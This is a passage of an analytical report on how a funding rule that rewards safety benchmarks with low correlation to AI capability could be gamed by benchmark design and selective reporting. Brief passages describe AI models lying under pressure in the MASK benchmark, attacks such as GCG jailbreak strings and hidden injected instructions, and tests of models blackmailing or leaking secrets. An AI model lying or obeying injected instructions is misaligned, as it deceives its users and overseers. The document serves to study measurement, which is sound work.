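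Holmström and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a worker who can move effort freely between a measurable task and an essential one that nobody can measure. Any reward for the measurable task draws all the effort to it, so the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. The result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Many safety researchers probably would, since they chose the field out of concern about the problem. For them, the equivalent of a fixed wage would be a grant that doesn't depend on the correlation.

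The discussion so far has assumed that the measured work is real. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), adds manipulation. The measure is *x* = *e*₁ + *e*₂, where *e*₁ is useful effort and *e*₂ is manipulation, but the employer benefits only from *e*₁. As an illustration, suppose useful effort costs the researcher *e*₁²/2 and manipulation costs *ke*₂²/2, so a higher *k* makes manipulation harder. A researcher who earns α for each unit of *x* chooses *e*₁ = α and *e*₂ = α/*k*. Manipulation then makes up 1/(1 + *k*) of the measured improvement, and the α that gives the greatest benefit after both costs is *k*/(1 + *k*).

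If faking takes nine times as much effort as real work, a tenth of the improvement is fake and the best reward is 0.9. If they take equal effort, half is fake and the best reward is 0.5. If faking takes a quarter of the effort, 80% is fake and the best reward is 0.2. Adding noise to a benchmark takes much less effort than finding a safety property that doesn't rise with capability, so *k* is probably low here, though nobody has measured it.

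### How much weight the measure deserves

A funder may care less about motivating researchers than about picking the right projects. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study that problem. Applied to research funding, their model describes the score that a project reports as

*x* = η + *m*βγ

Here η is the project's real separation from capability, γ is the researcher's ability or willingness to game, *m* is how easy the measure is to manipulate, and β is the weight the funder gives to the measure. Gaming contributes more to the score when β is higher. The funder wants each project's support to match η, and its loss is the square of the gap between them.

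In the paper's main numerical example, *m* is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Once the funder has adjusted for the average amount of gaming, the expected loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴, where (1 − β)² is the loss from responding too little to real differences and β⁴ is the loss from gaming.

| Policy | Weight β | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the measure | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust it as if nobody will game it | 1 | 1.00 |
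| Re-estimate the weight until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A naive funder estimates the weight from data that researchers produced before they had a reason to game, and in this example does no better than a funder who ignores the measure. A more careful funder lowers the weight after seeing new data, keeps adjusting it as behaviour changes, and eventually settles at 0.68. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, because a small reduction from 0.68 would reduce gaming with almost no loss of accuracy. Sticking to 0.59 takes discipline, because the applications that arrive under that rule would justify a weight of 0.74.

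The best weight is still well above zero, so the model doesn't support dropping the measure. But as manipulation gets easier or the stakes rise, the best weight falls towards zero. If gaming is slight and the researchers with the weakest projects do most of it, though, it squeezes the scores closer together, and the best weight can be greater than 1.

In some settings, manipulation destroys no information. If raising a score further is always easier for people with better projects, everyone may exaggerate and the scores will still show who is best. This condition probably fails for capabilities correlations, because noise in a poor benchmark can lower the correlation, so a careless designer can get a low figure with very little effort.

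### What a pass mark changes

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the funder responds smoothly to the score, so every small improvement earns the same amount. With a pass mark, only the small improvement that crosses the mark earns anything, and it earns a great deal. A funder or journal that wanted a pass mark could easily adopt the 40% line.

Holmström describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. A salesperson who reaches the target early, or who can no longer reach it late in the month, may hold sales back to get a head start on the next month. A fixed commission on every sale removes this incentive because each sale earns the same amount whenever it is made.

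Suppose a benchmark passes if its correlation with capabilities is no higher than 0.40, and passing is worth 100 units of effort to the researcher. Gaming takes 10 units for each 0.01 reduction in the correlation, while redesigning the benchmark so that it really is separate from capabilities takes 60 units whatever its starting point. A researcher whose benchmark starts at 0.38 does nothing. At 0.43, gaming takes only 30 units, so the researcher games the benchmark. At 0.55, gaming would take 150 units, so the researcher redesigns it. If redesign took 120 units instead, nobody would do it. Researchers with benchmarks above 0.40 and up to 0.50 would game them, and those with higher correlations would give up.

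Models of people facing an automated accept-or-reject rule give similar results. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), fully rational people change their behaviour only if they are just below the cutoff. People who misjudge the rule may also manipulate when they would have passed anyway, or when they have no chance. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between manipulation, which may fail, and real improvement, which takes more effort but always works. People close to the cutoff manipulate, while those further away improve if the effort required is low enough.

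Gaming would therefore be most common just below the cutoff, where the funder's decision is hardest. If ten benchmarks honestly measure between 0.35 and 0.40, and gaming brings ten more into that range from just above it, a result in the range is as likely to be gamed as honest. A result of 0.10 would still be fairly informative, because few researchers with bad benchmarks would bother to lower the correlation that far when 0.39 is enough. Funders could spread the incentive out by increasing rewards gradually as correlations fall, but a cutoff is hard to avoid because journals accept or reject papers and competitions have a limited number of winners.

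### When rewarding the measure still does good

Whether a reward produces real separation or fakes depends on what each costs and on the chance of being caught. Let passing be worth *V* to a researcher. Real separation costs *R*. Faking costs *F*, and with probability *q* the funder catches the fake, in which case the researcher loses the award and a further amount *L*, such as reputation or future grants. Real work pays *V* − *R*, and faking pays (1 − *q*)*V* − *F* − *qL* on average. Real work is the better choice when

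*R* < *F* + *q*(*V* + *L*)

Real separation must also cost less than *V*, or the researcher won't bother with it. If the funder never catches a fake, *q* is zero and the condition is that real separation costs less than faking. With *V* = 100, *R* = 60 and *F* = 10, real separation costs more, so the funder needs to catch more than half of the fakes. If a researcher who is caught also loses 100 in reputation, catching more than a quarter is enough.

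Measuring something truly separate from capabilities is easiest for researchers whose topic already has a low correlation with them. Someone who builds a test of resistance to jailbreaks, where correlations tend to be negative, can probably meet a 40% limit without trying. A reward can therefore do good by changing which topics people choose, even if it has little effect on how they design benchmarks. This helps only if the funder has good reason to want more work on those topics, because a low correlation doesn't show that they are important.

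Penalties deter only people who know they are gaming the measure, so they would not deter a designer who shortened a test to save money or who sincerely took a lower correlation as a sign of a better benchmark. To avoid rewarding these cases, the funder has to find out before making the award whether a low correlation comes from noise, whatever the designer intended.

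## How benchmark design can lower the measured correlation

Two benchmarks on the same safety topic can have very different capabilities correlations. Ren and colleagues found several such pairs when they ran existing benchmarks on their 26 chat models. In each pair below, one correlation is far above the 40% line and the other is under it. The designers presumably made their choices for ordinary scientific reasons, so the gaps aren't evidence of gaming, but they show how much a designer could lower the correlation if a grant depended on it.

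| Safety topic | Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on MMLU questions | Brier score: 95.5% | RMS calibration error: 20.1% |
| Social bias | BBQ, disambiguated questions: 76.8% | BBQ, ambiguous questions: −37.3% |
| Ethics | ETHICS: 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI: −49.9% |
| Robustness to adversarial inputs | ANLI: 81.5% | GCG attacks: −28.4% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice: 81.2% | TruthfulQA, written answers judged for truth: 32.8% |

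The calibration figures are correlations with MMLU accuracy, not with the capabilities score. They are still the clearest evidence of how benchmark design affects the correlation, because the models and their answers stay the same and only the scoring formula changes.

The choice of scoring rule can also change the correlation, as it does on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues had models write their own answers and used GPT-4o as the judge. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it contains nothing false. The correlation is 32.8% when answers are scored only for truthfulness and 72.9% when the score also includes informativeness. A designer could therefore move the benchmark below the 40% line by leaving informativeness out of the score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* similarly reports that balanced accuracy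 on an agent-safety benchmark closely follows MMLU, while specificity, the share of harmless cases that a model recognises as harmless, hardly does.

The two halves of BBQ test the same stereotypes but differ in how much information the questions give. An ambiguous question might be who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A disambiguated question includes the missing fact, so a model with good reading comprehension will get it right. BBQ's designers included the disambiguated questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on the disambiguated questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

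The other two pairs compare tests of different things. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise right and wrong in everyday situations, while MACHIAVELLI counts the harmful and power-seeking choices an AI agent makes in text adventure games. ANLI consists of reading puzzles that people wrote to fool the best language models of the time. A GCG attack adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request to make the model comply. These gaps show that words like "ethics" and "robustness" are broad enough to cover both an ability and a tendency. Even within ETHICS, the correlation ranges from 38.8% for questions about duties to 75.0% for questions about which outcome is more pleasant. A designer could therefore pass by keeping only the questions about duties.

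Changing a benchmark doesn't always lower its correlation with capability. AdvGLUE takes questions from an older language test, GLUE, and adds typos, swapped words and other changes meant to cause errors. GLUE's correlation was 61.7%, and AdvGLUE's was 65.5%. The correlation fell to 45.8% for AdvGLUE++, a later version with stronger attacks, but that is still above the threshold. Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks will be separate from capability. A designer may miss a target correlation at first, but can measure the result and try again.

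### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

The gap between the two calibration measures has an exact explanation. Let *c* be the confidence a model attaches to an answer, and *a*(*c*) the share of answers with that confidence that are right. The Brier score is then the sum of two averages:

Brier score = average of (*a*(*c*) − *c*)² + average of *a*(*c*)(1 − *a*(*c*))

The first average is the calibration error, which is zero when a model's confidence matches its success rate. The second, called refinement, gets smaller as the success rate approaches 100%. The RMS calibration error is the square root of the first average and leaves refinement out. Lower is better for both measures, and Ren and colleagues reverse them before computing correlations.

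Consider three models that each use a single level of confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1125 | 0.15 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A has a much better Brier score because it is right more often. Model C is badly calibrated but still has a better Brier score than B. Ranking models by Brier score therefore mostly ranks them by accuracy, whereas RMS calibration error ranks A and B equally and C last.

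Even for RMS calibration error alone, the correlation with accuracy varies. On chat models, it is 20.1% for MMLU, 38.6% for a set of medical questions and 47.9% for PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Temperature tuning, which rescales a model's confidence to better fit its success rate, lowers the correlations for MMLU and PIQA to −8.2% and −7.0%. All five are reasonable ways to measure calibration, but only one gives a correlation above 40%.

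Leaving refinement out also has a drawback, because a model can achieve an RMS calibration error of zero by reporting its average success rate as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. RMS calibration error, which has the lower correlation, is the better test of calibration but not necessarily of how useful the model's confidence is.

### What benchmarks with the same label have in common

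Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label agree only weakly on how to rank models. This makes a poor benchmark harder to spot, because disagreeing with the others is not unusual. They ran 56 benchmarks and analysed 48, after removing four that barely separated the models and four with faulty answer formats. Correlations between two refusal benchmarks, two bias benchmarks or two benchmarks of detecting unsafe content were often near zero or negative. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed more consistently.

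Answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared two statistical models, one that gives each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks and one that gives it a separate ability for each. They then tested how well each statistical model predicted held-back answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the predictions only slightly, by an average of 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label and 0.012 for capability benchmarks.

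Desai and colleagues also tested whether a shared label or a shared way of collecting and scoring answers better predicts how strongly two benchmarks correlate. They ran a regression across pairs of the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared score format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between scoring by an AI judge and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

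That result makes format and concept look easier to separate than they are. Only the refusal benchmarks in this group use an AI judge, so two benchmarks with the same format are often both about refusal. The most direct evidence that format matters apart from concept is a multiple-choice refusal benchmark in the SG-Bench collection, which clusters with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the refusal benchmarks that use a judge. Bias benchmarks provide further support, since gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark correlate more strongly than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average.

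None of the 12 benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' capabilities score uses an AI judge. A designer might therefore lower a multiple-choice safety test's correlation with that score by switching to written answers graded by an AI judge, without changing what the test asks about. Nobody has shown this by converting a set of benchmarks and measuring their correlations before and after.

Desai and colleagues' relabelling statistic for BBQ accuracy favours the label "reasoning" over "bias" by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also applied the statistic to OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The result was between −0.62 and −0.52 for every capability label they tried, so the method doesn't relabel everything as capability. This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic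 reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

### Adding noise

Choosing questions that are too easy is a simple way to make a benchmark noisy. Suppose models' true pass rates on a safety test average about 98%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. If the test has 100 questions and each answer is partly a matter of chance, the noise in a model's score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Reliability is then 0.6²/(0.6² + 1.4²), or about 0.16. By the attenuation formula, a true correlation of 0.90 with a noiseless capabilities score would appear as 0.35.

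*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports that average accuracy on widely used safety tests reaches at least 99% in one collection and 97.5% in another. Readers often can't tell how much of the remaining difference between models is noise, because safety benchmarks typically report single figures without confidence intervals. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a review of 210 benchmarks.

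Desai and colleagues found faulty scoring by accident when they compared their results with HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark results, for three models that both had tested. Four benchmarks required short answers in an exact format that the prompts did not show. On one of them, Llama-2-70B produced no answer that the scoring program could read. On another, the instructions specified a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong. Rankings on the four benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.25 with HELM's, compared with 0.74 for the other ten.

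The contrast is rough, because it involves only three models and Desai and colleagues chose the four benchmarks because they disagreed with HELM. The benchmarks also test capability, and nobody measured how the faults affected their capabilities correlation. Still, the case shows that careless scoring can scramble a ranking. Desai and colleagues noticed the faults because they wanted agreement with HELM, and a designer who wanted a low correlation would have less reason to look for them.

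### Reversing a capability test

A benchmark designer can turn a strong positive correlation into a strong negative one by treating higher scores as worse. Ren and colleagues did this with WMDP, a set of questions about weapons and hacking, whose correlations are all below −80%.

The reversal makes sense for WMDP because knowledge that helps someone build a weapon is dangerous, and researchers use the questions to test methods that remove such knowledge from a model. But the 40% line would apply equally to any reversed exam. A designer could take an ordinary chemistry test with a correlation of 85%, argue that chemical knowledge is hazardous, and report −85%. Reversal is an observed practice with a stated reason, but its use to game a funding rule is only a possibility.

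Refusals make a reversed score harder to interpret. When Desai and colleagues ran WMDP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. On a reversed scale, a model that refuses to give an answer it knows scores as safe as one that doesn't know it. If the most capable models refuse most often, the correlation moves towards zero, even though refusing doesn't reduce what the models know. The refusals may be a real safety gain, but the score no longer measures knowledge.

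### Choosing questions by their correlation

Benchmark designers usually write more questions than they need and keep the best. If they keep the questions with the lowest capabilities correlations, then report the benchmark's correlation on the same models they used to choose those questions, the reported correlation will be too low.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 questions and 26 models. Each question has a true correlation of 0.30 with capability, and the questions have nothing else in common. With only 26 models, the measured correlations will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The 100 lowest will average about −0.02. A benchmark made of those 100 questions has a correlation of about

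−0.02 / √(0.02² + 1/100) ≈ −0.2

On a fresh set of models, the chance differences disappear and each question is back at 0.30. Adding up 100 questions averages out everything except capability, so the benchmark's correlation is now about

0.30 / √(0.30² + 0.91/100) ≈ 0.95

The designer's benchmark is an almost pure capability test, but its published correlation with capabilities is −0.2. This can happen without dishonesty. A designer who uses the data to identify and remove questions that "look too much like a capability test" will also lower the correlation, though to a smaller degree.

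Selection can also find real differences between questions. Deniz and colleagues used one group of models to choose safety prompts that were difficult and on which the models disagreed, then tested those prompts on another group. In the new group, 94% of model pairs differed by more than one percentage point, compared with 85% for prompts chosen at random. The advantage carried over because some prompts really do separate models better. The researchers weren't trying to lower the correlation with capabilities, so this isn't an example of gaming the measure, but it shows how testing selected prompts on new models can distinguish real differences from luck.

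### Subtracting capability

A designer can also remove the correlation after the test is finished. The method is regression, which fits a straight line that predicts each model's safety score *S* from its capabilities score *C*. The designer then reports only what the line fails to predict:

Adjusted score = *S* − (*k* + *bC*)

Here *k* and *b* are the intercept and slope of the line. Across the models used to fit the line, the adjusted score always has a Pearson correlation of exactly zero with capability, and its rank correlation is usually close to zero. This holds for a good safety benchmark, a mathematics exam or a list of random numbers, so the zero correlation carries no information about the benchmark.

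Once a safety score has been adjusted by regressing it on capability, what is left may be mostly noise. If the original score has a correlation of 0.95 with capability, the adjusted score keeps 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of the original variance. If the original score had a reliability of 0.92, 8% of its variance was noise, which the regression doesn't remove. Noise then makes up about four fifths of the adjusted score's variance. The adjustment also depends on which models are included in the regression, so adding other models can make a model look safer or less safe even if its answers haven't changed.

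Regression has legitimate uses. Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies could subtract the main component of general ability from each benchmark to see what else the benchmarks share. The resulting zero correlation with that component is a starting point for analysis, not a finding. Ren and colleagues prefer measures that separate capability by definition, such as RMS calibration error, because later work can easily drop a statistical adjustment. Regression can make a benchmark look decorrelated, but none of these studies reports a designer using it for that purpose.

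### Mixing parts that cancel

A benchmark can have no correlation with capability even though each of its parts has a strong one. Suppose one part has a correlation of 0.8 and the other −0.6, and the designer puts both on the same scale. With weights of 0.43 and 0.57, the contributions are

0.43 × 0.8 − 0.57 × 0.6 = 0.344 − 0.342 ≈ 0

The correlations of ETHICS (82.2%) and the sycophancy test (−66.8%) with capabilities would roughly cancel if a benchmark combined the two with weights of 0.45 and 0.55. The overall correlation would be close to zero however the two parts relate to each other. A designer could call the result a benchmark of "moral integrity" and truthfully report that it is decorrelated from capabilities.

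Deniz and colleagues found an unintended case of cancelling, although it did not involve capability. They studied an existing leaderboard, aiXamine, which averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and two tests of whether its output contains harmful language. They wrote a new set of harmful requests and compared how it ranked models with how aiXamine ranked them. They measured agreement using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. The new test had a τ of −0.016 with the overall safety average and 0.670 with the average of the seven refusal tests.

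They attribute the difference to how models behave. A model that often refuses writes little for the language filter to judge, so it scores lower on that part, while one that answers at length scores well on the filter but badly on refusal. Combining the two scores hid most of the information about refusal, and a similar mixture could hide information about capability.

Opposing parts of a benchmark don't always cancel out. In HELM Safety, a separate leaderboard, a test of over-refusal correlated negatively with the new ranking (τ = −0.511), but the overall average still correlated positively with it (τ = 0.600) across ten models. A designer may also have good reason to combine opposing parts. Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal scores tend to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. A model that refuses everything would get top marks on a benchmark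 that rewards only refusal, so adding a test of harmless requests improves the benchmark, even if its correlation with capability falls.

### Honest separation in the MASK benchmark

Some low correlations come from a better definition of the safety property. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. Six of them had also worked on *Safetywashing*, which found that popular truthfulness tests mostly measure whether a model knows the facts. MASK counts a response as a lie only when it contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true.

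Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a factual statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The benchmark first puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false. It then asks about the same fact neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. An AI judge works out which version of the fact each reply supports, and a program compares the results. If the neutral replies agree with each other but not with the reply under pressure, the model has lied. If the neutral replies are consistent but false, the model is inaccurate, but it is still honest if it repeats the mistake under pressure.

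Across 27 models, accuracy had a correlation of 87.3% with training compute, and honesty had one of −59.9%. These are correlations with compute, so they aren't directly comparable with the capabilities correlations above. The same examples produced one score that rises with scale and another that falls. The benchmark separates the two by comparing each model with itself, without adjusting results across models.

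The negative correlation may partly reflect how the score treats ignorance. Evasive replies and cases where a model has no consistent belief don't count as lies. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so they have more chances to lie. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 40% of the examples and lies in half of those. It lies in 20% of all examples, so its honesty score is 80%. A large model that has a consistent belief in 90% of the examples and lies in 40% of those scores 64%, even though it lies less often when it has a consistent belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues also use a version of the score that excludes examples without a consistent belief, which avoids this problem.

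A negative correlation of 60% therefore can't distinguish MASK from a reversed capability test, but an experiment that changes the safety property while leaving capability alone can. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, which raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. They also trained the models' internal activity to resemble what honest instructions produce, which raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Neither change gives a model much new knowledge, so the score seems to respond to honesty. A complete test would also confirm that accuracy stayed the same.

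Two other checks support the benchmark. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its reply matched MASK's verdict in 83.6% of the cases MASK had classed as clearly honest or dishonest. In a sample of 150 examples, verdicts based on human labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. Both checks show a fair amount of error, but a benchmark of random numbers would fail them.

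An experiment of this kind would expose a benchmark that doesn't respond to the safety property at all. The tricks also leave traces of their own:

| Reason for the low correlation | What a second look would find |
|---|---|
| Noise | The correlation strengthens when the team repeats the test many times and averages the scores |
| Reversed capability test | A model that knows nothing gets one of the best scores |
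| Questions chosen by their correlation | The correlation returns on models that played no part in the choice |
| Regression on the same models | The unadjusted score has a high correlation, and the adjustment fits new models less well |
| Parts that cancel | Each part has a strong correlation of its own |
| Real separation | The score changes with the safety property while capability stays the same |

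Each of these checks can give misleading results on its own. A model that knows nothing would also do well on the basic MASK score, because it has no beliefs to contradict. A real safety property can have a different correlation with capabilities in new models if developers have changed their training methods.

### Whether a low correlation was ever meant as proof

A defender of the measure could reply that these criticisms address a claim nobody made, since Ren and colleagues themselves warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. They use the correlation mainly to identify benchmarks that developers could use for safetywashing. A noisy or reversed benchmark causes little trouble for that purpose, because a developer can't reliably raise its score by building a more capable model.

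The reply is correct about what Ren and colleagues wrote, but it doesn't protect a funder who rewards low correlations. Readers can easily take their advice to design decorrelated benchmarks to mean that a low correlation is a sign of a good benchmark. *PropensityBench*, for example, calls its weak correlation a critical finding, although noise in the benchmark or in the measure of capability could also produce a weak correlation.

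*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) calls nine of the benchmarks with low correlations "safetywashing-proof". It also computes how the nine correlate with one another in Ren and colleagues' data. Many of these correlations are very low, so benchmarks that fall below the 40% line don't necessarily measure the same kind of safety. The exceptions are the three jailbreak tests, which clearly correlate with one another. Pure noise could not produce that agreement, so they measure something consistent that doesn't rise with capability. It may be resistance to jailbreaks in general, but all three tests use the same collection of harmful requests, HarmBench, so some of the agreement may come from the shared material.

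## How selective reporting can lower the measured correlation

After finishing a benchmark, its authors still choose which models to test, which capability benchmarks to compare it with and which results to publish. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 forum post by some of the researchers behind *Safetywashing*, summarised their paper. A reader replied that the correlation could be gamed through the choice of models.

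The reader argued that a capabilities correlation reflects the history of AI development more than it reflects the benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable and have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety scores can rise together even if neither causes the other. If developers began removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the correlation for benchmarks of that knowledge would turn positive. An author who wanted a low correlation could fill the panel with models that had been through safety interventions.

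One of the paper's authors agreed that a correlation depends on both the models and the capability benchmarks. The author did not claim that it would stay the same for more capable models or for models with new kinds of safety training, but saw it as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. The author thought the method made most sense within one class of models (those built with the same mix of techniques) or even one family. The author did not address the remark about gaming in the reply.

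Whether the reader's trick works depends on which models have had the safety training. Suppose 26 models rank in exactly the same order on safety and capability, so the correlation is 1. An author replaces the three weakest with versions that are just as weak but have had heavy safety training, and these take the top three places for safety. Each of the three now differs by 23 places between the two rankings, and each of the other 23 models differs by three:

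Σ*d*² = 3 × 23² + 23 × 3² = 1,794

ρ = 1 − (6 × 1,794)/(26 × 675) ≈ 0.39

Replacing three of the 26 models is enough to bring a perfect correlation below the 40% line. If the author had replaced the three strongest models instead, the correlation would still be 1. The forum exchange contains no example of anyone lowering a correlation this way.

### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, the audit by five independent researchers, provides the most detailed evidence on how much these choices matter for safety benchmarks. The researchers ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from nine developers, using the official code and scoring.

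| Benchmark | What the model does | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Uses tools that return data containing hidden malicious instructions | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Receives harmful tasks that take several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Faces hidden instructions while working in a simulated office chat system | 5 |

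The researchers scored the same R-Judge answers in four ways. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe records that it labels safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. F1, the official score, combines recall with precision, which is the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct. The table gives each score's rank correlation with two capability tests across 20 models.

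| Scoring rule | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

An author could therefore report anything from 0.07 to 0.76 using the same questions, models and answers. These are correlations with single tests, so they are not strictly capabilities correlations, but a reader would probably interpret them the same way.

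An author would also have a defensible reason to drop the official F1 score. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Switching to specificity would fix this problem and lower the correlation with MMLU to 0.16. But specificity has the opposite flaw, because a program that labelled everything "safe" would get a perfect score. Balanced accuracy gives both programs 0.5, and its correlation with MMLU is 0.71.

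The choice of models mattered as much as the scoring rule. Specificity's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 to 0.16 when the panel grew from nine models to 20. Even with 20 models the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% margin of error running from about −0.3 to 0.6.

The researchers themselves were misled by a small panel. Across seven models, the correlation between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64, which they took as a sign that models good at one were bad at the other. They dropped the idea after finding a correlation of 0.02 across 18 models. Leaving out a single developer's models could still move the 18-model figure as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

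One way to follow the forum advice about families would be to restrict a panel to one developer, but this gives even less stable results. The audit also tested 40 models on whether they avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation with capability was −0.16 overall, but 0.71 among Anthropic's five models and −1.00 among Mistral's four. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a developer with four models has a 1 in 24 chance of showing a perfect negative correlation by luck alone.

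How a benchmark treats failed answers can also change a ranking. AgentHarm's safety score is 1 minus the share of the harmful task that the agent completed, so a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scores 30.4% on GPQA (guessing would give 25%), had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in the main comparison. The audit did not measure how much of that score came from refusals and how much from failed attempts. Where weak models get credit for failing, the correlation between safety scores and capability will be lower than it would be if the scores measured only willingness to do harm.

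On InjecAgent, the same model gave a usable output in only 116 of 300 cases, and it resisted the hidden instructions in 31.9% of those. Counting every unusable output as safe would raise its score to 73.7%, just above the 71.3% that Gemini 2.5 Flash would get under the same rule. Counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 12.3%. More capable models produced usable outputs more often, so the choice of rule affects weak models most. An author could state that choice in one sentence of an appendix that few readers would check.

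The audit shows that results are sensitive to such choices but does not allege that anyone has exploited them. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) similarly argues that an audit's own conclusions can come from software details that aren't visible in the published numbers. Its demonstration covers five safety benchmarks but only two models.

### Narrowing the range of capability

An author can lower a correlation by testing only models of similar ability. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Height and weight, for example, are strongly correlated among all children, but less strongly among children of the same age.

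Suppose safety and capability have a correlation of 0.8 across all available models, and put both on a scale with a variance of 1. Capability then accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance in safety scores, and other things account for the remaining 0.36. Now the author keeps only models whose capability has 30% of the full spread, measured by the standard deviation. The part of the variance due to capability shrinks to 0.64 × 0.3² = 0.058, while the other part stays at 0.36. The correlation in the narrower panel is

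√(0.058/(0.058 + 0.36)) ≈ 0.37

If capability follows a normal distribution, keeping only the middle 40% of models reduces the spread this much. An author with 26 models would keep about ten. Keeping the top half leaves 60% of the spread, which lowers a correlation of 0.8 to 0.62 and one of 0.6 to 0.41. The calculation assumes that safety rises steadily with capability and that safety scores scatter equally around that trend at every level of capability.

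A team may reasonably test only the newest large models, without any bad motive, because those are the ones people use or because older ones are no longer available. Conversely, adding a dozen tiny models that do badly on everything raises the correlation but does little to show how the benchmark would rank two leading models. The appropriate range of capability depends on which models the reader wants to compare, so a correlation is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how widely capability varied.

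Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on existing benchmarks in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*. They compared dozens of benchmarks covering more than 200 models, choosing models either at random or with neighbouring ranks. Benchmarks agreed less when the models had neighbouring ranks, and the difference from random selection grew as the number of models fell. The benchmarks mostly measured capability, but the same arithmetic applies to safety benchmarks.

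Part of the drop comes from noise, because luck often determines the order of closely matched models. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, in which one developer's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the difference in scores was too small to support the claim that the higher model was better. A rank correlation across a narrow panel depends largely on comparisons like these.

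### Choosing the comparison and the statistic

The measured correlation also depends on which capability test an author uses as the reference. Perlitz and colleagues computed Kendall's τ between pairs of benchmarks, using 20 randomly chosen models for each pair. Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, had a correlation of 0.87 with MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but only 0.36 with the Open LLM Leaderboard, although all three are supposed to measure general quality. A safety benchmark is unlikely to correlate equally with all three, so PropensityBench's low correlation with the Arena rating might not hold for another measure of capability.

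When only a few models are tested, the correlation between two benchmarks can depend heavily on which models are chosen. Perlitz and colleagues found that the correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models they included. Most of the studies they discuss used high agreement to validate a new benchmark, but some used low agreement as evidence that a benchmark measured something new. Researchers who propose decorrelated benchmarks also argue from low agreement, so the freedom to choose models could help them report a lower correlation.

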